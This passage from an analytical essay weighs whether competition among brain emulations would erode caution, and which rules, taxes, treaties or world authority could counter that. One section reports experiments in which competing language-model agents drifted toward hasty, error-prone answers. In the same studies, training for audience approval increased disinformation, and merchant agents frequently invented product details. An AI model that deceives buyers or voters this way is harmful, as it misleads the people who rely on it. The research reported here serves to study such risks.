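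Suppose two lineages can claim a contract worth 10, and a dispute would cost each of them 5. An overconfident lineage sometimes challenges a stronger rival and loses 5. At other times, a stronger rival overestimates the lineage and withdraws, so the lineage gains 10 without a dispute. It also never gives up a contract it would have won. Whether overconfidence is a good policy overall depends on the ratio of the contract's value (*r*) to the cost of a dispute (*c*), which is 2 here.

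When errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins if the ratio is above about 0.7, and underconfidence wins if it is lower. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at the boundary. In a simpler version, where every error has the same size, overconfidence alone is stable above 1.5, and selection favours underconfidence below one third. Between those values, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can persist, and so can an accurate population if the errors are small. If a conflict harms the winner a fifth as much as the loser, overconfidence wins in the bell-curve version when the ratio is above about 0.45.

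Cheap backups would make many conflicts less damaging for emulations, which on this model favours overconfidence in everyday competition. A war that might destroy a lineage's archives would be very damaging, and so would favour underconfidence. The model also measures success by the average payoff from each contest. This leaves out the possibility that one ruinous loss ends a lineage, so the model probably makes boldness look somewhat better than it is.

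Johnson and Fowler found that the bias selection favours grows with uncertainty about an opponent's strength. If the leading clans knew one another as well as Hanson expects, selection might produce only slight overconfidence in familiar contests. It could still produce a great deal when clans met new rivals or used new technology, which is where mistakes may be hardest to reverse. But the bias concerns strength rather than morals, so a lineage could greatly overestimate its chances in a dispute and still refuse to edit its workers' minds.

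### Experiments with competing language models

Researchers cannot put emulated people into a competitive market, but they can use AI agents based on language models, which are also easy to copy. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and gave it a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

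Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, they paid no fines for errors but paid one unit for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Instructions to double-check calculations survived in the first market, while instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" emerged in the second.

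The agents knew nothing about the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory. As in the earlier selection arithmetic, the population changed without any agent deciding to become less careful. The second market penalised long answers, not accuracy, but agents running on this model tended to make more mistakes when they wrote less. This supports the earlier worry that employers who rewarded speed could unintentionally eliminate workers' habit of stopping to check. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

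Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise could have been due to chance, but it might mean that the rewording itself favoured careful instructions. If so, accuracy fell in the token market despite that tendency.

Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as evidence in a dispute about whether AI systems will evolve in harmful ways. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in 2026 that such systems are domesticated, not feral, and so not yet a Darwinian threat. Emulations chosen by employers would be domesticated in the same sense. The token market suggests that domestication offers limited protection, because selection removed a trait the designers had not priced even though they controlled all the rules.

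El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition that changes a model through training. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of twenty people who chose between two versions of each text. They then trained the writing model on the winning version and, in one of their two methods, also on the audience's reasons. The table shows some results for the method that used those reasons. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50%.

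| Task and model | Gain in percentage points | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou found that harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem they examined, although the models had been told to be truthful. Most of these problems remained uncommon, and the Llama model's posts became more accurate and won more often. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons. In an emulation economy, the equivalent of this training would be altering workers according to what sells, which is closer to value drift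 caused by competition than to selection between lineages.

Later studies suggest that competitors keep some restraint when they have not yet gone through repeated selection. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents for sellers described their products to agents for buyers. Every seller model exaggerated without being told to, but in 16 of 20 markets the exaggeration stayed mild even though bigger claims could be profitable. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. The rate fell over time and was unrelated to how capable the models were. Misconduct was more likely when an agent was short of stock, which is a bad sign for emulations living near subsistence.

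*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports that merchant agents under pressure to win sales invented product details in 43% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and on how the instructions asked for honesty. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals had little effect. A warning about damage to the agent's reputation reduced the rate substantially in two models, to 48% and 43%, but it stayed at 81% and 72% in two others. This fits the expectation that prudence survives competition better than restraint that brings the agent no benefit, though the experiment tested honesty, not caution about irreversible steps.

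None of this is strong evidence about emulated people. A few sentences of instructions can make a careful language model hasty, whereas a person's temperament comes from genes and decades of experience. The arithmetic agents also received reworded instructions each generation, so they varied far more between generations than exact copies would. Their tasks lasted minutes, and none of them could save money, leave the market or refuse to be copied. Emulated people would also know what the market was rewarding, and they could try to change the rules together if they disliked the result.

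## Can rules or a global authority protect cautious minds?

People could change what an emulation economy rewards. Bostrom points out that laws, institutions and attitudes already affect which kinds of people flourish, so a society that deliberately favours some traits is not just supporting the unfit. He thinks a society can protect the minds he calls eudaemonic only by preventing fitter rivals from appearing or by changing the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic minds become fitter. The same two options exist for cautious minds.

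Bostrom thinks prevention alone would fail, because some people already have the wrong preferences and new kinds of mind would keep appearing. He would use it only when it is ethical, takes few resources, and addresses a harm that is clear in advance.

### Choosing the first people scanned

Choosing careful people to scan requires the least agreement, because a single project can do it. Shulman treats selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations as a first step towards global coordination. He thinks emulations would probably try to set up a global authority if they could, but that competition might give them quite inhuman values before they succeeded. If the first emulations were benevolent, their values would have less time to drift from human ones.

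A careful project that finished first would also have the advantages of experience and reputation that Hanson expects early emulations to have. In his book, he says the first cities to support emulations would benefit too. But testing takes time, and a rival that skipped it might finish first.

Rivals might also scan people whom a careful project would refuse to consider. Oesterheld notes in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that children might adapt to an emulation economy more easily than adults, so countries ruthless enough to scan them could gain an advantage. The children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely to be psychopathic themselves, could also gain an advantage. Oesterheld says such arguments should change estimates by a few percentage points at most.

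### Limits on copying

A legal right to refuse copying would prevent an employer from copying a cautious worker and then altering the copy. But cautious emulations would still become rare, because every refusal leaves the job to someone more willing.

A cap on the number of copies of each person would directly limit how selective employers could be. Suppose an economy has a trillion jobs for emulations. If 1,000 clans fill them, each clan has a billion members on average. With a cap of a million copies per person, employers would need a million different people. In the earlier example, investors chose 1,000 originals from a million candidates. Under this cap, they would have to accept every candidate, including the most cautious.

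The cap would be expensive because employers would have to scan and train a thousand times as many people, many of them less productive than the best 1,000. A country without a cap could sell the same work for less.

Hanson expects people to evade such limits. In 1994, he suggested that they might use cryptography to hide their copies even from a world government. In his debate with Hughes, he mentions that instead of inspecting every computer, regulators could estimate how many workers each product requires and investigate firms that declare too few. They would have to revise these estimates constantly if workers kept improving, and they would have trouble telling an unusually efficient firm from a dishonest one.

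Others expect or want more regulation than Hanson assumes. Oesterheld "tentatively" expects more, and so has reservations about Hanson's predictions of emulations' values, but does not argue the point there. Hughes says he would favour strong regulation to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, because he considers such rapid change dangerous and undemocratic. He argues that societies should regulate, which is little evidence that they would. Hanson's book briefly discusses laws against copying and stronger global governance as variations on its scenario, so he does not rule them out.

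Hanson also argues that trying to delay emulation could make the outcome worse. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would eventually develop the technology anyway. Meanwhile, computers would become cheaper, which would increase the first emulations' advantage over later ones. The transition would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of war and other instability.

This is a serious objection to a ban on developing emulations. If the ban collapsed, copies of a handful of people might make up most of the population before anyone could check how cautious those people were. The objection is weaker against a cap that allows scanning but limits copying, because the cap would stop the first few clans from filling every job. The cap would work only if it could be enforced despite the evasion Hanson predicts.

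### Taxes and subsidies

Hanson prefers taxing emulations to forbidding them, mainly to compensate people who lose their wages. Bostrom would use taxes to change which minds prosper. In his outsourcing scenario, a ban on renting mental modules would prevent much useful work, while a tax would still allow renting where it brought the largest benefit. The revenue could support minds that kept their own abilities. He does not want to eliminate every competitor, since some might make eudaemonic agents richer. Even robots without consciousness could do so, although they would own property themselves.

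Bostrom argues that voluntary support may not save eudaemonic minds, even if many people value them, because their survival is a public good that benefits everybody whether or not they pay for it. A million people might all want these minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on other things and the minds disappear. Restraint that preserves options has the same problem, because when one lineage makes sacrifices to keep a choice open, the choice stays open for everyone.

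A modest tax on bold emulations could be enough to protect cautious ones. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that cautious emulations double every round while bold ones multiply by 2.2, and that both types own equal wealth per copy and spend it on new copies. If a government took 9.1% of the bold emulations' wealth each round, the two groups would grow equally fast. If it also gave the revenue to cautious emulations, each would receive more as its type became rarer, so the cautious share would stop falling. That share would settle at about 11% of the population with a tax of 1%, and at about 55% with a tax of 5%.

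The government would also have to identify the cautious, and the subsidy would give everybody a reason to imitate them. It could avoid some of this difficulty by instead taxing actions, such as destroying an archive or removing a worker's ability to object, whoever did them. A reckless lineage would have a financial reason to hold back unless a taxed action would earn it more than the tax.

Such taxes could also look unfair. Hanson notes that if each copy counts as a person, taxing emulations to support ordinary humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. A cautious lineage that had made few copies might also be rich per member and receive money from billions of workers near subsistence. Hanson warns that taxing emulations especially heavily, or keeping them apart from other people, could encourage rebellion, because violence is more common between separated groups.

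### When one jurisdiction stays out

A single country could adopt a cap or a tax, but Bostrom argues that selection would then "simply reemerge at a higher level". Cautious lineages would remain competitive inside the country. But the country would produce less than rivals that pursued only output, and those rivals would gradually gain control of more of the world's resources. The protected lineages would then become marginal along with the country, or its government would repeal the protection to keep up.

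How long this takes depends on how much the rules slow growth. Shulman expects emulation economies to double within weeks, so even a small slowdown would matter quickly. The table assumes an unregulated economy doubles every four weeks.

| Doubling time under the rules | Size of an initially equal unregulated rival after one year | Time for an unregulated rival with 1% of the world economy to draw level with the rest |
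|---|---|---|
| 4.2 weeks | 1.5 times as large | 10.7 years |
| 5 weeks | 6 times as large | 2.5 years |
| 6 weeks | 20 times as large | 1.5 years |
| 8 weeks | 91 times as large | 1 year |

If two equal economies grew at present-day rates of 3% and 2.4% a year, the faster one would be six times larger after about 300 years. If they instead doubled every four and five weeks, it would be six times larger after one year. Shulman expects nations with stricter rules to respond by abandoning them. If they did not, the less regulated nation might spread its values as it grew more powerful, or become strong enough to disarm the others.

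The last column is more encouraging for cautious people. If almost everyone adopted mild rules, one small country that stayed out would need longer to catch up than the year or two that Hanson estimates for the whole era. The large economies would matter most if nobody could move hardware and investment to the small country. But investors would have a strong incentive to move them, and emulations could follow by sending themselves as data.

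A large lead would also give a cautious country time to stop and think. In its discussion of advanced AI, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a country or coalition well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the crucial moment without losing the lead.

Even a short pause could be useful to emulations. A country six times the size of a rival that doubled every four weeks could stop growing for about ten weeks before the rival caught up. In that time, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience almost 200 years of discussion. A small group could do the thinking, so the country would not need to keep its whole population idle. But discussion could not settle questions that depended on slow experiments or on the opinions of people at ordinary speed, and the country could take such a pause only once.

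### Treaties enforced by joint teams of copies

Competitors could avoid the penalty for restraint by holding back together. Forethought describes the difficulty of doing this with AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Cooperation is easier when countries face the same choice repeatedly and can detect cheating. With doubling times of five weeks inside a treaty and four outside it, a cheater who went undetected for eight weeks would gain about 32% on the others, so inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly.

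Shulman proposes inspectors made from copies. Two countries that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by copies from its own lineage, would both contribute copies to joint inspection teams. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all the members could check the information reaching the team. Each member would have a separate way to raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public, so that nobody could use a code to pass on secrets. Operators would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, so a country could show them its defences without fearing that they would remember the details and help an attacker.

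A treaty could ban risky alterations to minds until the results of a trial were in. A cautious lineage would not fall behind by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. All the leading powers would have to join, because otherwise outsiders could grow faster.

The number of lineages on a team would matter more than the number of copies. If inspectors from three lineages each had an independent 20% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Ten copies from one lineage would tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that all ten missed it could stay close to 20%. Regularly reset inspectors would also forget each visit, so they could miss a violation that was obvious only from comparing several visits, unless their brief public reports contained enough detail.

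The inspectors would also need to accept routine deletion or resetting. Many of the people the treaty protected might refuse such work. Their safety would then depend on minds chosen for loyalty to a government, and the treaty would need to be precise enough for loyal inspectors to enforce it properly.

Hanson says that regulating copying would require surveillance, "which is hard to manage", but he describes ways to make surveillance less intrusive. Police could send spurs to study private records and report only legal violations before ending. Two parties could put copies of themselves into a "safe", a sealed system that releases only one bit of information, such as whether a suspicion was justified. Hanson expects spurs and safes to make strong central rulers more practical too, because rulers could put their own spurs in the most trusted posts and use safes to reassure citizens. Rulers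 could also think faster than the people they governed.

### One authority for the whole world

Shulman thinks these inspection arrangements could grow into a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. It would have no outside competitors, so it could give up some output to protect less productive minds. It would also have to prevent challenges from within, for example by taxing some types of mind more heavily and banning the creation of the most dangerous ones.

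A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or an extremely powerful machine, among other forms. Bostrom also includes a moral code so widely held that people enforced it themselves. He thinks a singleton could interfere very little with ordinary life and allow experiments, because it could step in later if one went badly. This would suit cautious minds, since they mainly need an authority to prevent the few irreversible steps.

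A singleton by definition has no outside rivals, so its founders would need the agreement or submission of every power able to compete. Space colonies could later become rivals, so Bostrom suggests giving all colonists, and the minds they create, a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, or postponing settlement until the singleton's founders knew how to do this reliably. Shulman thinks emulations would have to create a singleton before they spread too far into space.

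Bostrom argues that a singleton is more plausible than it may seem, because political cooperation has expanded in scale over history. Better lie detection or a series of disasters might lead people to cooperate further. But political integration has taken thousands of years, whereas Hanson's emulation era might last two years, so the trend is weak evidence about whether governments could agree in time.

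Hughes prefers Bostrom's essay to Hanson's because it looks for a policy, but doubts that it would inspire much public enthusiasm. He says most people would not want to live under a tyrant or a superintelligent machine, and would not trust a shared moral code to deter people from breaking it. In the same debate, he discusses Russell Wallace's suggestion that a powerful, friendly AI should divide the world into regions that could not interfere with one another. Cautious lineages might then have their own region. Hughes objects that anything able to enforce the boundaries would hold power over everyone, so people would still have to make it accountable. The boundaries would also have to stop dangers that spread between regions, including a disaster that destroyed every archive.

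Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how such a regime might last. Even the most powerful past rulers eventually died, and their successors had different aims. Its example is a scenario in which Stalin uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that government could have lasted indefinitely.

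Forethought adds that a regime able to design its citizens might need no secret police, since it could create people who approved of it. Emulators who could alter minds only crudely could do something similar by copying people who already approved. The public's support would then be poor evidence that the regime governed well, just as the contentment of workers selected for being content is poor evidence that a hard life is good.

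Hanson's objections to central control are mostly about monitoring and evasion, though he told Hughes that he does not argue for trusting political elites. The risk of permanent oppression is a stronger reason for cautious people to hesitate about central control. Unrestrained competition might slowly reduce their influence, but a hostile global authority could remove it immediately and delete every archived copy of them.

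### Would cautious people build it?

Bostrom and Shulman discuss whether a singleton is necessary and how it might arise, but not who would be willing to create one. One can infer from their arguments that the people most careful to keep options open might be the least willing. Founding a permanent world authority is about as irreversible as a political decision can be, and nobody could be certain that it would turn out well.

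A right to dissolve the authority might not reassure them. Forethought quotes a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the future becomes locked in when it goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. This can happen even if the people in charge remain free to change course, because they may never want to.

However, restraint does not always mean refusing to found a singleton, since delay can also close off choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a singleton founded today has a 20% risk of becoming oppressive, and that a year of study would cut that risk to 10%. Each year of waiting also has a 10% chance of making agreement impossible. Founding it now gives an 80% chance of a good authority, and waiting a year gives 81%. If a second year of study cut the risk only to 8%, waiting two years would give about 75%.

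A cautious person might still choose the second year, because it would lower the overall chance of an oppressive authority from 9% to about 6.5%, and permanent oppression might be much worse than uncontrolled competition. Equally cautious people could disagree about when to act, depending on which irreversible outcome they feared more.

If cautious people held back from creating a global authority, somebody else might write its constitution. As with other steps that one clan can take alone, the first clan to try would probably be the one most confident in its own judgement. Doubters who joined early could argue for limits on the authority's powers, but their support might also make a dangerous project more likely to succeed.

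Any limits that cautious minds won would have to leave the authority stable. Bostrom says a singleton must prevent internal developments that could overturn its constitution. If a simple vote could abolish the authority, lineages that expected to benefit from renewed competition would try to win that vote. But making the authority impossible to abolish would be an irreversible choice, which cautious founders should avoid.

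Forethought suggests that new institutions should expire unless people renew them, which would make founding an authority less risky. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The essay's main example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent terms started five years later, and the terms came into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and a similar start might persuade cautious lineages to join an authority.

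Emulations would make it hard to choose the length of a term. A 20-year term would outlast Hanson's whole era if the law counted calendar years. If it counted 20 years of a typical fast emulation's experience, the term would end after about a week, leaving people at ordinary speed little time to read the proposals for renewal. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. In an economy that doubled every month, each such term would be shorter in calendar time than the last.

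The authority would also influence who voted on its renewal, because its taxes and limits would have determined which lineages grew. Founders could reduce this bias by archiving a broad sample of the people first scanned, reviving them at each renewal, and letting them study the authority's results before voting. These voters would bring the prejudices of the founding generation, but the authority could not have selected them for loyalty. This would work only if inspectors from several lineages guarded the archive, since anyone who controlled it could choose which voters to wake.
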